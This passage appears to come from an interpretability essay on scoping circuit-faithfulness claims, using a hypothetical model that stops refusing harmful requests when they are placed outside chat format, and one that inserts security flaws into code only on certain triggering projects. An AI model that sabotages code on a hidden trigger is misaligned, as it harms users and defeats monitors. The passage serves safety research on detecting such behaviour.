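A hypothetical model refuses a request only if it represents the request as harmful (h = 1) and the text is in the usual chat format (r = 1). A researcher studies refusal using only prompts in chat format. The resulting circuit contains only h, just as the circuit in the "Traceback" example left out the Python signal. It correctly predicts every refusal in the test data and seems to show that the model refuses whenever it represents a request as harmful.

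Suppose someone now puts the same request inside a document that isn't in chat format. The model still represents the request as harmful, so h is 1, but r is 0 and the model complies. A monitor that read only h would predict a refusal. The researcher could not have learned this from the faithfulness score, because the circuit predicted the model's behavior correctly on every prompt in the study.

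The same problem arises when the behaviour is harmful. Suppose a model inserts a security flaw into code only when it recognizes a certain kind of project. A circuit found on such projects could explain how the model chooses and writes the flaw, which would help us detect the behaviour as it happens and perhaps block it. But we couldn't learn from the circuit which other projects trigger the behaviour, so we couldn't use it to argue that the model is safe everywhere else.

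A circuit without its recognizers can still support a safety claim about the context where the researcher tested it. To extend the claim to other contexts, the researcher needs separate evidence about what switches the behaviour on.

### Wording the claim

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, offer a useful way to state such limits. They define an explanation as valid only relative to a given distribution of inputs and a given error rate ε. On all but a fraction ε of inputs, the explanation's steps must match the model's, and replacing the model's steps with the explanation's must leave the output unchanged.

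A researcher can estimate ε by checking a random sample. If none of 1,000 prompts fails a check, the failure rate for that check is below 0.4% with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to prompts from the same distribution. An account of refusal that mentions only h could pass on chat prompts and fail badly on documents. Under the definition, completeness on chat prompts and completeness on documents are separate claims.

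For circuits, a properly scoped claim should also state the ablation, the metric and what the researcher held fixed. A general form would be:

> This circuit accounts for a stated share of metric F on prompts of type X when we hold every component outside it at its average over reference data R. We have not tested whether the model also needs components whose outputs are the same throughout X and R.

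For the original IOI circuit, this becomes:

> These 26 heads produce 87% of the model's average logit difference between the two names on IOI prompts from 15 templates, when all MLP layers run and we hold every other head at its average over ABC prompts from the same template. We have not identified the components that make the model output a name at all. When we removed some subsets of the 26 heads, the logit differences of the circuit and the full model were up to 3.09 apart, so the circuit also doesn't fully explain how the model chooses between the names.

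A researcher who wants to claim more can run the circuit outside its original context without changing the stored averages. For IOI, the researcher could test it on sentences that stop where a verb belongs and measure the total probability of names at the last token. The full model should give names a low probability there. If the circuit still gives names a high probability, the stored averages are probably supplying the signal that a name comes next, and the researcher can look for the components that normally produce it.
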